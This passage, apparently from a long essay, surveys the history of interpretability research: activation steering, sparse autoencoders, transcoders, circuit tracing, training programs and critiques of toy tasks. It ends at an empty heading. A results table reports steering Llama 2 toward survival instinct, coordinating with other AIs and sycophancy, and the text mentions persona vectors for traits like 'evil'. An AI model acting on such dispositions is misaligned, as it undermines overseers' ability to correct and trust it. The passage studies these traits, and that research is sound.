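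At the mouse's starting square this result is trivial, because the subtraction gives exactly the activations of a maze without cheese. But the team computed the vector only at that square and used it at all the others, where the subtraction is not guaranteed to give those activations. They also tried random numbers of similar size, which made the mouse's movements incoherent.

Two other results showed that the vector's effect was narrow. Adding it did almost nothing, which suggests that it did not represent a general desire for cheese. In the paper version, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) found that a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two tiles of its original position. Grietzer had suggested that subtracting the vector signals to the network that there is nothing to see at that spot, which fits both results. He also found a channel in the network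 that tracks the cheese, and Turner then showed that changing a single activation there could draw the mouse to a chosen place.

The team speculated that the same arithmetic could change a language model's behavior. Turner gave this a 60% probability early in the project, lowered it to 35% when other vectors failed in the maze, and finally raised it to 65% after further results.

Turner, Mini and MacDiarmid then tried the technique on language models with other collaborators. The method in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart et al., 2023) subtracts the activations for one prompt from those for a contrasting prompt, multiplies the difference by a chosen coefficient, and adds the resulting vector to the model's activations as it processes a new prompt. They used it on GPT-2 XL, which has about 1.5 billion parameters. But a vector made from a single pair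 is noisy, because the two prompts can differ in many ways besides the intended one.

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, dealt with this by averaging over hundreds of pairs. Both prompts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question, such as whether the model consents to changes in how it speaks. They differ only in the answer letter at the end. One letter matches the behavior of interest and the other matches its opposite. The steering vector for layer L is

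**v** = (1/N) Σ [**a**(p, c₊) − **a**(p, c₋)]

Here N is the number of pairs, p is a question, c₊ and c₋ are the two answers, and **a** is the activation vector at layer L on the answer letter. To steer the model, the researchers multiply **v** by a positive number to encourage the behavior or a negative one to discourage it, then add the result at every position after the user's prompt.

For Llama 2 13B Chat, a conversational model with 13 billion parameters, they measured the average probability it gave to the answer matching each behavior on 50 new questions:

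| Behavior | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting correction | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 |
| Preferring immediate reward | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

Most of these are large changes for a vector that takes less than five minutes to compute on one GPU. The exception is sycophancy, where adding the vector made the matching answer slightly less likely. A system prompt that told the model to show the behavior raised the score more than the vector did for immediate reward, refusal and sycophancy, and less for the other four. Using the prompt and the vector together often worked best, and brought the score for accepting correction to 0.93.

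A vector can have less effect in conversation than multiple-choice results suggest. When the smaller 7-billion-parameter model answered open-ended questions, adding the refusal vector left GPT-4's rating of its refusals unchanged at 4.62 out of 10, but the vector for immediate reward raised the rating from 1.65 to 4.38.

Panickssery and colleagues describe the effect of steering on the model's general abilities as minimal. On a simplified version of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the average probability of the correct answer was 0.63 without steering and ranged from 0.57 to 0.65 with it. The largest drop, six points, is noticeable, but most of the changes were smaller. Stronger steering made the model's writing visibly worse, so the researchers limited its strength.

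MATS also supported this project, and its coauthors included Turner and Evan Hubinger of Anthropic. Turner had the idea of subtracting activations in the maze, and the fellows built the tools and worked out much of what the vector did. Panickssery's team then made the method more reliable and tested it on models trained for conversation. A later project, *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target?*, credits the maze work with leading to the discovery that steering works in language models.

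That is a fair description of how Turner's group arrived at its method, but it leaves out other people's work. Subramani, Suresh and Peters had extracted steering vectors from language models in 2022. They searched for each vector by optimization, while Turner's group only had to run the model twice and subtract one set of activations from the other. In 2023, another team made a model more truthful by applying averaged differences in activations to selected attention heads. The fellowship projects produced a simpler and more general method, which others could easily try on bigger models. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025), for instance, extended it to the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2.

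Fellows in the Anthropic Fellows program took up the method in 2025. *Persona Vectors*, by Chen, Arditi and colleagues, automated the writing of contrasting prompts, so a researcher only has to supply a short description of a trait such as "evil" or "sycophantic". The fellows averaged activations over whole responses instead of using a single answer letter, and worked with two open models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. They used the vectors both to cause personality changes and to monitor for them during further training. Surprisingly, adding an undesirable trait's vector during training made the finished model less likely to show the trait. A plausible reason is that the vector already moves the model toward the trait, so training on the data changes the weights less.

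### Transcoders and circuit tracing

An SAE shows which features are present at one point in a network, but not how the network computed them. The neurons between one layer's features and the next layer's may each respond to a mixture of features. Tracing a circuit through them is difficult because the effect of one feature on another can change with the input.

Transcoders replace the neurons. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda trained them in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024). The architecture is almost the same as an SAE's, with an encoder, a wide list of mostly inactive features, and a decoder. The difference is in the target. An SAE takes in **x** and tries to reproduce **x**, while a transcoder takes in what enters a layer of neurons and tries to reproduce what comes out:

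‖MLP(**x**) − **x̂**‖² + α‖**c**‖₁

MLP(**x**) is the output of the original neurons, and **x̂** is now the transcoder's imitation of it.

This makes connections between layers easier to read. Each feature in an earlier transcoder adds a fixed direction to the activations, and each feature in a later one looks for a fixed direction. The direct influence of the first on the second is roughly

(strength of the earlier feature) × (overlap between the two directions)

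If the earlier feature has strength 2 and the overlap is 0.5, it adds 1 to the later feature's input. The strength varies from sentence to sentence, but the overlap depends only on the weights. A researcher can therefore look for possible connections without running the model on any text, then check which ones are active in a particular sentence.

Dunefsky and colleagues trained transcoders on models with about 120 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters. The transcoders' features were about as easy to interpret as those of SAEs, and the imitation was at least as accurate for a given number of active features. Because a transcoder only imitates the neurons, it may produce the right output by a different route, so researchers have to test any circuit they find by intervening on the original model.

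Nanda, who mentors MATS fellows, was the senior author. Others had already suggested training a sparse network to imitate a layer, and the paper's main contribution was a method for using such networks to trace circuits. Much as with SAEs, newcomers working with a mentor turned an existing idea into something people could use.

In its 2025 work on circuit tracing, Anthropic extended transcoders to cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and every later one. This shortens the circuits, since a feature that persists through ten layers no longer has to appear ten times. The researchers then drew graphs of which features influenced which others on a given prompt.

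*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model whose size Anthropic has not disclosed. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas before answering "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, it answered "Sacramento". The method has a large gap, because it takes attention patterns as given and doesn't explain why a head attends to one word over another. Cunningham, the former MATS fellow, was a coauthor.

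Outsiders couldn't repeat the work on Claude because its weights are private. In May 2025, participants in the Anthropic Fellows program released open-source software that draws the same kind of graph for public models, including Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion. Anthropic researchers, who had developed cross-layer transcoders, mentored the fellows. In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism*, Goodfire trained cross-layer transcoders on an even smaller model, GPT-2 small, to see whether they would recover the mechanism behind a well-understood task.

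### How much of this was new

Researchers in language processing can point to a precedent for nearly everything above. Saphra and Wiegreffe call sparse encoding a longstanding interest of their field and list papers on it going back to 2018. They trace steering vectors to the word vectors of the early 2010s, when researchers found that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". They also classify SAEs as a kind of probe that needs no labels. If that is right, the usual doubt about whether the model uses what a probe finds also applies to SAEs.

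The objection counts against any claim that fellowships invented these methods. Anthropic's researchers concede something similar about their own work, writing that their decomposition "is not new" and is the usual one in dictionary learning. They preferred SAEs to more sophisticated algorithms partly because those algorithms might find features that the language model itself cannot access, whereas an SAE's encoder is about as powerful as one of the model's own layers. They also found SAEs much easier to run on billions of examples.

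The fellowships also deserve some credit for making methods easier to use. A method from a 2021 paper is little use to someone who can't run it on the model they care about. The fellows' projects came with public code and ran on public models with little compute. Cunningham's group could train an autoencoder in an hour, and anyone who can load a model can compute a steering vector.

Adoption is harder to credit to the programs. Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute the flurry of work on SAEs to Anthropic's results, and note that whatever Anthropic publishes often becomes a focus for the newer community. By May 2024, Anthropic had scaled SAEs from a one-layer model to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Circuit tracing also reached most people through Anthropic. The fellowship projects did more to bring users to steering than to any other method.

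The evidence supports a more limited version of the claim that short programs built the field. They were good at quickly testing whether a promising idea, usually a mentor's, worked on a language model. Several groups were often doing this at once, so any one program was less essential than its list of papers suggests. This overlap also gave the field independent checks. For example, the two SAE papers of 2023 are more convincing together than either would be alone.

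AI systems can now do some of this work. In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, a MATS project, the researcher gave Claude a benchmark of synthetic data with known features, much like Conjecture's in 2022, and left it to improve an SAE overnight. The SAE's F1 score rose from 0.88 to 0.95. After another day, with occasional advice, the score reached 0.97, which matched a probe trained with the correct labels. Part of the gain came from an algorithm the researcher had never heard of, which Claude had found in a 2010 dictionary-learning paper.

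## How courses, software and problem lists spread the methods

Nanda suggests that people new to interpretability build a steering vector for happiness in GPT-2 small, using 32 happy and 32 sad prompts written by a language model. They then steer GPT-2 with the vector and check whether another model rates its text as happier. The exercise is essentially a beginner's version of the method that MATS fellows tested on Llama 2 in 2023.

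For a method to spread like this, newcomers need software that gives them access to activations, lessons that explain the method, and problems to try it on. Nanda played a large part in supplying all three, so his preferences reached many people who never worked with him.

### A library for reading and changing activations

Nanda wrote the software library TransformerLens in 2022, after leaving Anthropic's interpretability team. Anthropic had an internal tool for inspecting models, called Garcon, and he found nothing like it outside the company. Public software made it easy to run or train language models but offered little help with inspecting them.

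TransformerLens puts a labeled access point, called a hook, at each intermediate step of the model's computation. Users can do two things there:

- **Read.** A single command runs the model and returns its output along with a copy of the activations, including how much each attention head drew on each earlier word.
- **Change.** The user attaches a short function to a hook. When the model reaches that step, the function receives the activation and returns a replacement. Returning zeros removes a head, returning an activation saved from another sentence is activation patching, and returning the same activation plus a fixed direction is steering.

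The first versions of TransformerLens worked with GPT-2 and models built like it. An early tutorial, *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, put the number of supported models at more than 40 and used GPT-2 small as its example. Every model ran through one shared implementation, so a user could repeat an experiment on a different model by changing the model's name in the code. Nanda ran the same code on 40 models to find induction heads, which help a model continue a sequence it has already seen.

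The drawback was that someone had to convert each new kind of model before anyone could study it this way. The developer of *graphpatch*, a competing library, gave this as one reason for writing it. This matters much less now that TransformerLens supports more than 9,000 models from over 50 families.

### A week of interpretability lessons

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a London bootcamp that teaches programmers the skills for AI safety research. The summer 2023 program lasted six weeks, and eight of its 24 taught days covered transformers and interpretability. Participants built a transformer from scratch and then worked through exercises, many of them from Nanda's public material. For its final project, one group did further work on the maze network in which Turner's team had found the cheese vector.

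Kathryn O'Rourke and Callum McDougall (2023) reported that participants in that course rated the interpretability lessons above all the others. O'Rourke and McDougall also thought the course spent too much time on the subject. They believed newcomers like interpretability partly because experiments give quick feedback and need little computing, and partly because programs like ARENA have produced so much teaching material for it. People may therefore choose a topic because they have already been taught it, which is a separate reason from project length or career rewards.

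By early 2026, ARENA spent one of its four taught weeks on interpretability. It had 29 participants that winter, out of about 370 applicants. In five days they covered the circuit for Bob and Alice, superposition, probes and sparse autoencoders, and replicated some of the main results. On average, they rated their confidence in interpretability at 3.7 out of 10 before the course and 7.0 after it, and guessed that learning the same material alone would have taken 3.2 weeks. They also rated their enjoyment at 9.7, so they may have overestimated their progress. ARENA did not compare them with people who studied alone.

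Many more people have used the exercises than have attended the program. By late 2023, an online group for people working with the material had over 300 members, and another training program had asked to reuse parts of the material.

### One problem from the list

In *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2022), Nanda tried to give newcomers somewhere to start. He graded the problems by difficulty, mostly according to how long he thought they would take:

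| Grade | Nanda's rough guess |
|---|---|
| A | A few days to two weeks, after learning the basics |
| B | At least several weeks, but approachable for beginners |
| C | Possibly a two- to three-month internship |
| D | Only a rough idea, which needs planning first |

So the problems on the list are sized for projects. Nanda acknowledged that he had focused on concrete problems where progress would be easiest and left out many important but vaguer ones.

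Problem 2.4 asks how a model forms three-letter acronyms. Given a phrase like "the Ringmaster Friendship Union (", the model should continue with "RFU". Nanda graded the problem B, marked it as exciting, and suggested GPT-2 small, which is fairly good at the task. His general advice for such problems translates into four steps:

1. Treat the model as a black box. Try many phrases and see what makes it fail.
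2. Guess how a transformer could do the task. Perhaps some heads look back at the word whose initial comes next and copy the letter.
3. Find the parts of the model that matter most.
4. Try to prove the explanation wrong, starting with any boring alternative, and then test it on many more phrases with stricter methods.

For the third step, the researcher could change "Union" to "League", so that the last letter should be L instead of U. Let *d* be the model's score for U minus its score for L, measured just after it has written "RF". The researcher runs both phrases, then repeats the original run with one head's activations copied from the "League" run. The share of the change that this head carries is roughly

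(*d* original − *d* patched) / (*d* original − *d* League)

If *d* is 4 for the original phrase and −4 for the "League" phrase, and patching one head lowers the original's *d* from 4 to 1, that head accounts for about 3/8 of the difference between the phrases. GPT-2 small has only 144 heads, so the researcher can try every one. The measurement works cleanly only if the model treats each letter as a separate token, so the researcher must also choose suitable phrases.

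One person claimed this problem on the list's public sign-up sheet in July 2023, but nobody has added a finished result. *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?* (2024) used an existing technique to extract a circuit for the task, though the list may or may not have prompted that work.

Nanda later told beginners to start with even smaller projects. In September 2025 he recommended spending at most a month on the basics, then two to four weeks on mini-projects of one to five days each. After that, he suggested working in sprints of one to two weeks and dropping the project at the end of each sprint unless it looks truly promising. A project can still run for a long time if it keeps passing this test, but one that shows nothing in its first two months would probably be dropped.

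### From a hackathon to a published tool

Alex Foote's work on neurons began at an Alignment Jam hackathon in late 2022. About 70 people took part, online and in five cities, and submitted 25 projects. Nanda gave an introductory talk on TransformerLens, then called EasyTransformer, and judged the entries with Esben Kran.

Researchers often try to work out what a neuron does by reading the passages that activate it most. Those passages can be long, and most of the words may be irrelevant. Foote's program removed words one at a time to find the shortest piece of text that still activated the neuron about as strongly as the full passage. It then used BERT to suggest replacements for each remaining word and measured the neuron's activation again.

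One neuron in an eight-layer language model had an activation of 2.90 on what looks like a figure reference from the source code of a scientific article. Changing a digit in the reference made no difference. Removing the two punctuation marks at the start lowered the activation to 0.04, and replacing the reference code with the word "thumb" lowered it to 0.02. A reader could hardly have told which of these details mattered from the original passages alone.

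Nanda liked the entry but pointed out a mistake. A GPT-style model processes text from left to right, so a neuron's activation at the fifth token can't depend on the sixth. Trimming or replacing words after the token with the highest activation therefore reveals nothing about that activation.

Both judges coauthored the paper that followed about five months later, *N2G* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023). Its method merges the shortened and altered examples into a graph of the contexts that activate a neuron. The graph can also predict the neuron's activations on new text, and comparing these predictions with the real activations measures how much of the neuron's behavior the graph captures. A longer version, *Neuron to Graph* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), appeared in May. In October, *DeepDecipher* (2023) included the method in a tool for looking up neurons, with Foote's help.

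Nanda's list includes some of the same ideas. In its part on techniques, *200 COP in MI Techniques Tooling and Automation*, he suggests truncating text to find the shortest example that activates a neuron, and using a model like BERT to find similar text. He had told Foote that the idea was new to him, so the hackathon probably influenced the list here, rather than the reverse.

The hackathon produced an idea and a rough program. Turning them into a paper took months more work and several experienced coauthors. Foote's entry was also a winner, so it is weak evidence about typical entries. Another winner studied a method for editing facts in a model. After an edit that placed the Louvre in Rome, mentioning the Louvre was enough to make the model say that Barack Obama was from Rome. The method's original tests had missed this side effect.

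### What became of the participants

The hackathon's organizers asked participants how likely they were to work on interpretability. Among the 28 who answered, the average rose from 52.5% to 60%. MATS has followed its fellows for longer, in surveys that cover all of its research areas:

| Survey | Who answered | Had published | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 alumni survey | 72 people, 46% of alumni from the first four programs | 68% | 78% were working on AI alignment, including independently |
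| Spring 2024 extension | 16 people at the end and 18 about five months later, from a group of 36 | About 75% | 17% had no paid position |
| 2025 alumni survey | 123 people, of whom MATS analyzed 106 | 64% | 33% had a paper at a leading conference |

The 2024 MATS survey counted forum posts as publications, and the most common kind was a post on LessWrong, which 45% of respondents had written. The 72 respondents were 46% of the alumni, which implies about 157 alumni in all. The true share who had published could be anywhere from 31% to 85%, depending on those who didn't answer.

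In the extension survey, almost all fellows said they had continued because, after ten weeks, they were just building momentum and were far from publishable results. Fellows working on interpretability usually praised the field's software and tutorials, including TransformerLens. Most fellows wanted to join a leading AI company, but MATS could not identify a clear case of someone who had planned to do so and succeeded. Its publication figures are inconsistent, because the report gives 57% first as the share of published work that a conference accepted, then as the share of all fellows with a peer-reviewed paper.

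In the 2025 survey, the publication rate was 75% for cohort 7.1 but 33% for cohort 8.1, the latest, whose members had had less time to publish. The 64% and 33% in the table combine all cohorts. MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to answer. It writes in its summary that alumni credited connections and credentials more often than skills, but the most common answer in its table, chosen by 32 people, is better research or technical skills. The employment figures are hard to trust because 94% of the latest cohort is recorded as working at AI safety organizations and 100% at leading AI companies.

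Responding to these surveys was voluntary, and none of them has a comparison group. In the 2024 survey, 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, but they were guessing. MATS also selects strong applicants, many of whom might have done well anyway. In 2026 it had some 2,200 applicants and made about 120 offers. Comparing fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place would give much better evidence. MATS already scores and ranks its applicants, so it could probably do this.

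### Whether shared tools narrowed the choice of questions

TransformerLens and hardware limits both made GPT-2 small the easy choice. Nanda advised beginners to study the smallest model that could do a task and to avoid models like GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters, for a first project. A free online notebook could run a model of about 1.5 billion parameters, while GPT-NeoX needed several GPUs or a very expensive one. By 2025 he was recommending Qwen3, a newer family of public models, as the default for research, though he still told people to practice the basic techniques on GPT-2 small.

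The effect on which questions researchers studied may have been stronger. Nanda recommended tasks where the model produces a single token and there are two natural candidates, one right and one wrong, because a researcher can then measure the difference between their scores. The Bob and Alice task fits this form perfectly, and acronym tasks fit it with a little care. A question like how a model plans an essay is much harder to study this way. Of the 38 problems about circuits in real language models, 11 extended the Bob and Alice paper.

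The sign-up sheet, *200 Concrete Problems In Interpretability Spreadsheet*, gives some idea of what people then chose. Among the first 90 problems, 10 of the 11 graded A have a volunteer or a link to some work, compared with 10 of the 44 graded B. Volunteers didn't simply prefer toy models, although critics object that many of the listed problems are toys. Only one of the 23 problems about toy language models has a volunteer or a link, and none of those 23 has a plain A grade. Expected difficulty seems to have mattered more than the kind of model. The sheet is incomplete, since the acronym paper is missing from it.

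Five of the problems concerned larger models, and the sheet has an entry for only one of them: how a language model adds two-digit numbers. Nanda had warned that small models would not be good enough for this problem. The linked work includes two posts about a toy transformer that subtracts, and an explanation of addition that the sheet also lists under the artificial tasks.

In July 2024 Nanda wrote in a note on the list that it was fairly out of date and no longer a reliable source of problems, partly because it left out sparse autoencoders. Sharkey and colleagues published a new collection of open problems in January 2025. Nanda was a co-author, as were Arthur Conmy and Stefan Heimersheim, who had both done early projects with TransformerLens. But at least four people volunteered for problems on the old list after Nanda's note, the last in May 2025.

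## The case that short projects steered the field toward easy problems

Buck Shlegeris, who helped organize REMIX, argued much of this case before the program began. *Apply to the Redwood Research Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment (REMIX)* (Nadeau, Xander123 and colleagues, 2022) invited newcomers to explain behaviors of a language model, probably GPT-2 small. Shlegeris wrote there that Redwood had so far chosen behaviors to study because its researchers expected them to be easy to interpret. He called this "streetlight interpretability", after the joke about a drunk who loses his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there.

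Redwood's researchers had also taken a first look at how a model chooses between "is" and "was". The choice seemed to depend on a huge number of small effects, and Shlegeris guessed that most of what language models do is more like this. If he was right, behaviors that follow a few clear steps are exceptions, and a method that works only on them will leave most of what a model does unexplained.

Even so, Shlegeris thought the research alone would probably justify the program, though he admitted that the decision also depended on training people and getting practice with large projects. Studying a new behavior might reveal something surprising, like the pointers in the apple sentence. Explaining behaviors had also led Redwood to develop causal scrubbing, which tests an explanation by swapping out the activations it treats as irrelevant and checking whether the model still does the task. This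 test can reject an explanation but can't confirm one. Shlegeris still found new examples useful, though he said it was believable that they would become less so after about ten more projects. Redwood was working separately on methods for messier cases, and he thought that work might well be the best direction of all.

His admission is about how Redwood chose its tasks, and Redwood's researchers had made those choices before any participant faced a deadline. But a month-long program for dozens of newcomers needs dozens of questions that someone can answer in roughly that time, which gave Redwood a reason to look for more tasks of the same kind.

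### A circuit of 26 heads

Redwood's main example was indirect object identification, the task in the sentence about Bob, Alice and the apple. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Bau Lab's *Circuit Discovery* lists Kevin Wang, the first author, as a Harvard freshman who did the work at Redwood.

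The researchers measured the logit difference, the kind of gap between two scores that Nanda later recommended to beginners:

LD = score(Mary) − score(John)

Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small scored the right name an average of 3.56 higher than the wrong one, and it preferred the right name 99.3% of the time. The model turns scores into probabilities with an exponential, so a difference of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John" (e³·⁵⁶ ≈ 35).

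A person could do the task in three steps: list the names (Mary, John, John), cross out any name that occurs twice, and say the one that is left. Wang and colleagues found 26 attention heads that together do roughly this:

| Group | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | At the second "John", detect that the name has already occurred |
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
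| Induction heads | 4 | Use that information to detect the repetition by another route |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Turn the name movers' attention away from the repeated name, the subject (S) |
| Name mover heads | 3 | Copy the name they attend to into the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Mostly take over if the name movers stop working |

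These are 18% of the model's 144 heads. The paper reports 1.1% because it counts each head separately at every position in the sentence.

To find the heads, the team developed path patching, a more selective kind of activation patching. For one head it works like this:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a copy with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Peter gave a drink to". The copy has no right answer.
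2. Run the original again, but give this head its activations from the copy. Hold all the other heads at their original values, so that the change can't reach the output through them.
3. Measure how far the logit difference falls.

The researchers worked backward from the output. Patching any of three heads near the end of the model sharply lowered the logit difference. On average, 59% of the attention of these heads, called name movers, went to "Mary". To test whether they copy names in general, the team calculated what each head would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

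Next, the team looked for heads that affect where the name movers attend, and found the S-inhibition heads. These carry two signals, one for which name occurred twice and one for where it first occurred. By patching in activations from sentences with altered signals, the researchers could estimate how much each one matters:

LD ≈ 2.31 P + 0.99 T

P is 1 if the position signal is intact and −1 if it points to the other name. T is 1 if the name signal is intact, 0 if it comes from an unrelated name, and −1 if it comes from the other name in the sentence. With both intact, the formula gives 3.30, and the measured value was 3.55. Reversing only the position gives −1.32 (−0.99 measured), so the model gives "John" the higher score. Position therefore affects the result more than twice as much as the name. Another round of patching identified the heads that detect the repetition.

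### What the circuit leaves out

The team then removed all three name movers by replacing their activations with averages over sentences with unrelated names. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads compensated by copying the name. The researchers identified eight of them as backups. They suspected the cause was dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training and so favors networks that can do without any one part.

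Backup heads make it hard to tell whether an explanation is complete. When the researchers removed every head outside the circuit, the remaining 26 reproduced 87% of the logit difference. A smaller circuit of 13 heads, with no backups or negative name movers, came even closer to the full model. But if a model has two mechanisms and either one is enough, a circuit containing only one will reproduce its performance perfectly. So the team also removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model, and compared the results. The 26-head circuit stayed close to the model when they removed random sets of heads or one whole group. The 13-head circuit did much worse on this test. But when the researchers searched for bad cases, they found sets of heads whose removal made the 26-head circuit and the model differ by up to 3.09, nearly as much as the full model's original logit difference of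 3.56.

Variengien later tested the circuit with causal scrubbing, which Redwood planned to require of REMIX participants. The circuit kept about half of the logit difference, or 22% in a stricter version of the test. He still thought it was one of the best short descriptions of how the model does the task, but not as good as the 87% had led him to believe. The circuit also does not explain what the neurons do, although the model could no longer do the task when the researchers removed all the neurons after the first layer.

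Redwood picked the task because it was easy, yet the resulting explanation was still only partial. Critics can fairly ask how the same methods would ever handle "is" and "was". But the work was not trivial, and it uncovered backup heads, which researchers might not have found in a simpler network.

### What made the task tractable

Wang and colleagues wrote that they chose the task because it is linguistically meaningful and has an interpretable algorithm. The algorithm mattered most because they could write down a plausible solution before looking inside the model, then search for parts that carry it out.

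They also controlled the prompts closely, generating them from 15 templates with 100 first names and 20 common words for places and objects, each a single token long. Every sentence from a template therefore had the same layout, so averaging a head's activations over many sentences made sense. Swapping the names produced a matching sentence with no right answer, which path patching requires.

The logit difference narrowed the question further, because researchers had to explain only why the model gave one name a higher logit than the other, not when it would produce a name at all. GPT-2 small gave the right name an average probability of only 49%, so it would often have written something else. A stricter score can make the model look worse. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% on this task, probably because it counts an answer as correct only if the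 right name is the model's top choice.

The choice between "is" and "was" has some of the same advantages. Both words are single tokens, and a researcher could subtract one score from the other just as easily. But the task has no short algorithm. The tense can depend on a date, another verb, or whether the person in the sentence is dead, and each clue may shift the score a little. Choosing a task that is easy to measure may therefore distort the field less than choosing one whose solution people can already state.

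### Why researchers kept returning to it

In late 2022 it made sense to look for any success at all. In *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, Nanda called this circuit "maybe the third example" of a well-understood circuit in a real model. Nobody knew whether such circuits could be found in language models, and a hard task would have been a poor test because a failure could have meant either that the methods were bad or that there was no circuit.

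That argument gets weaker with each new circuit. Nanda later thought the search for circuits was reaching diminishing returns, though he still wanted at least ten from small and medium-sized language models. This is close to Shlegeris's guess, and neither thought the field should keep collecting easy examples indefinitely.

Researchers have kept using the original example anyway. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* gives four reasons for choosing it in 2026: the model gets some prompts right and others wrong, the answer is a single token, the prompts vary in controlled ways, and earlier papers provide results to compare against. Each new paper strengthens the last reason. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes GPT-5's description of the circuit, which names several of the main head groups but credits the work to Anthropic instead of Redwood. If a language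 model can describe a circuit from its training data, that circuit is a poor test of whether an AI agent can discover circuits.

A reviewer who had helped the team respond to the paper's academic referees thought the early focus on algorithmic tasks may have drawn attention away from memorized phrases and loose rules of thumb, which language models also rely on. A few early choices could plausibly steer a field this way even if no one were short of time, since a researcher with five years and a good budget also benefits from a familiar task with published results.

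### Whether toy tasks crowd out useful ones

Stephen Casper, who had given Wang's team feedback on the paper, argued in 2023 that mechanistic interpretability researchers kept choosing toy tasks when they should have been building tools that engineers could use. He accepted that GPT-2 small is not a toy model, but thought the team had cherry-picked the task. In English, the indirect object isn't always the name that occurs once. In Casper's example, Alice reminds Bob that it is Charlie's birthday and that Charlie wants roller skates, so Bob gives someone roller skates, and the model has to name the recipient. Bob and Charlie both occur twice, so the three-step algorithm would answer "Alice". GPT-2 small correctly answers "Charlie", so it must be able to do something that the algorithm leaves out.

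Casper argued that people use neural networks for problems whose solutions nobody can write down as a program. If a person can easily guess the mechanism, the problem isn't of that kind, and solving it gives little evidence that an interpretability method will work where people need it. He expected failures in advanced AI systems to have complicated causes, so practice on simple mechanisms might not help anyone find them.

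He wanted researchers to judge interpretability by whether it lets people predict how a model will handle new inputs, change its behavior by editing it, or replace it with something simpler. Other kinds of interpretability research, he noted, had already found hidden triggers in networks and removed neurons responsible for biases. He wanted exploratory work to continue but take up a smaller share of the effort. He thought this was a good time to adjust because large programs were bringing many junior researchers into the area.

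Wang and colleagues had tested a modest prediction: if the circuit works by detecting the repeated name, repeating the other name as well should make the model choose the wrong name more often. They added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" to the middle of the prompt, and the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence used John's name, which the prompt already repeated, the rate was 0.4%, so the added length wasn't the cause. The model behaved as predicted, but the researchers conceded that someone could have found these prompts without knowing the circuit.

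Casper's criticism of the tasks holds up fairly well, but it is much weaker as evidence that short projects were to blame, because several of his examples came from full-time researchers at AI companies. OpenAI's researchers had studied how an image model detects curves, and Anthropic's had studied induction heads mostly in small models. Short programs also produced some of the practical work he wanted, such as research on steering Llama 2. A few months can evidently be enough to do useful work if a suitable method already exists.

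### Whether a few months is enough to learn which questions matter

Roman Leventov, a software engineer interested in AI safety, put more of the blame on the programs' length. In a 2023 open letter to the MATS organizers, he argued that independent researchers in a young field need to be unusually good at the philosophy of science, meaning how to choose a question and what counts as evidence for an answer. University students are supposed to absorb this from their advisors over several years. Leventov doubted that this works well even at universities, and thought it was much less likely to work in a program that lasts months. Among the latest cohort's seminars, he found almost nothing on the subject apart from a debate on how much to invest in interpretability and a session on technical writing.

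For interpretability, he wanted people to choose experiments that test a prediction of some theory of how neural networks work. He objected to the reasoning that people can pick problems more or less at random because someone will have to solve them all eventually. On this view, a newcomer who explains how GPT-2 forms acronyms may do careful work and still learn little about networks in general, because no theory depended on the answer.

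A MATS organizer replied that the winter 2022–23 cohort already had workshops on research strategy and individual meetings with staff to discuss it. Leventov said this sounded like most of what he was suggesting, although he hadn't been able to see it from outside. So his description of the program was partly wrong. It is harder to say whether a few workshops can replace years with an advisor. The MATS surveys don't answer this because they measure papers and jobs, not how well fellows choose questions.

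Another reply was that Leventov had misunderstood what the projects were for. One commenter wrote that fellows often took them from Nanda's list of open problems and often did them to build their skills. Students in older sciences also spend years on problems that no serious researcher would work on, and nobody judges where chemistry is going by a first-year experiment. Leventov answered that this assumes the problems on the list are easier than testing a theory, and he wasn't sure anyone had checked.

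The training defense works well for the exercises at ARENA, which have known answers, but less well for REMIX, which was mostly research and whose organizers hoped for important discoveries. They also gave training as a reason for running the program, so participants were supposed to learn and produce findings at the same time. If easy problems are for practice, people should move on to harder ones. Some have, including Arthur Conmy, another author of the indirect object paper, who later helped Sharkey and colleagues write their collection of open problems. But he is one of the successes, and nobody seems to have tracked what the members of a whole cohort were working on three years later.

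### Selection for visible results

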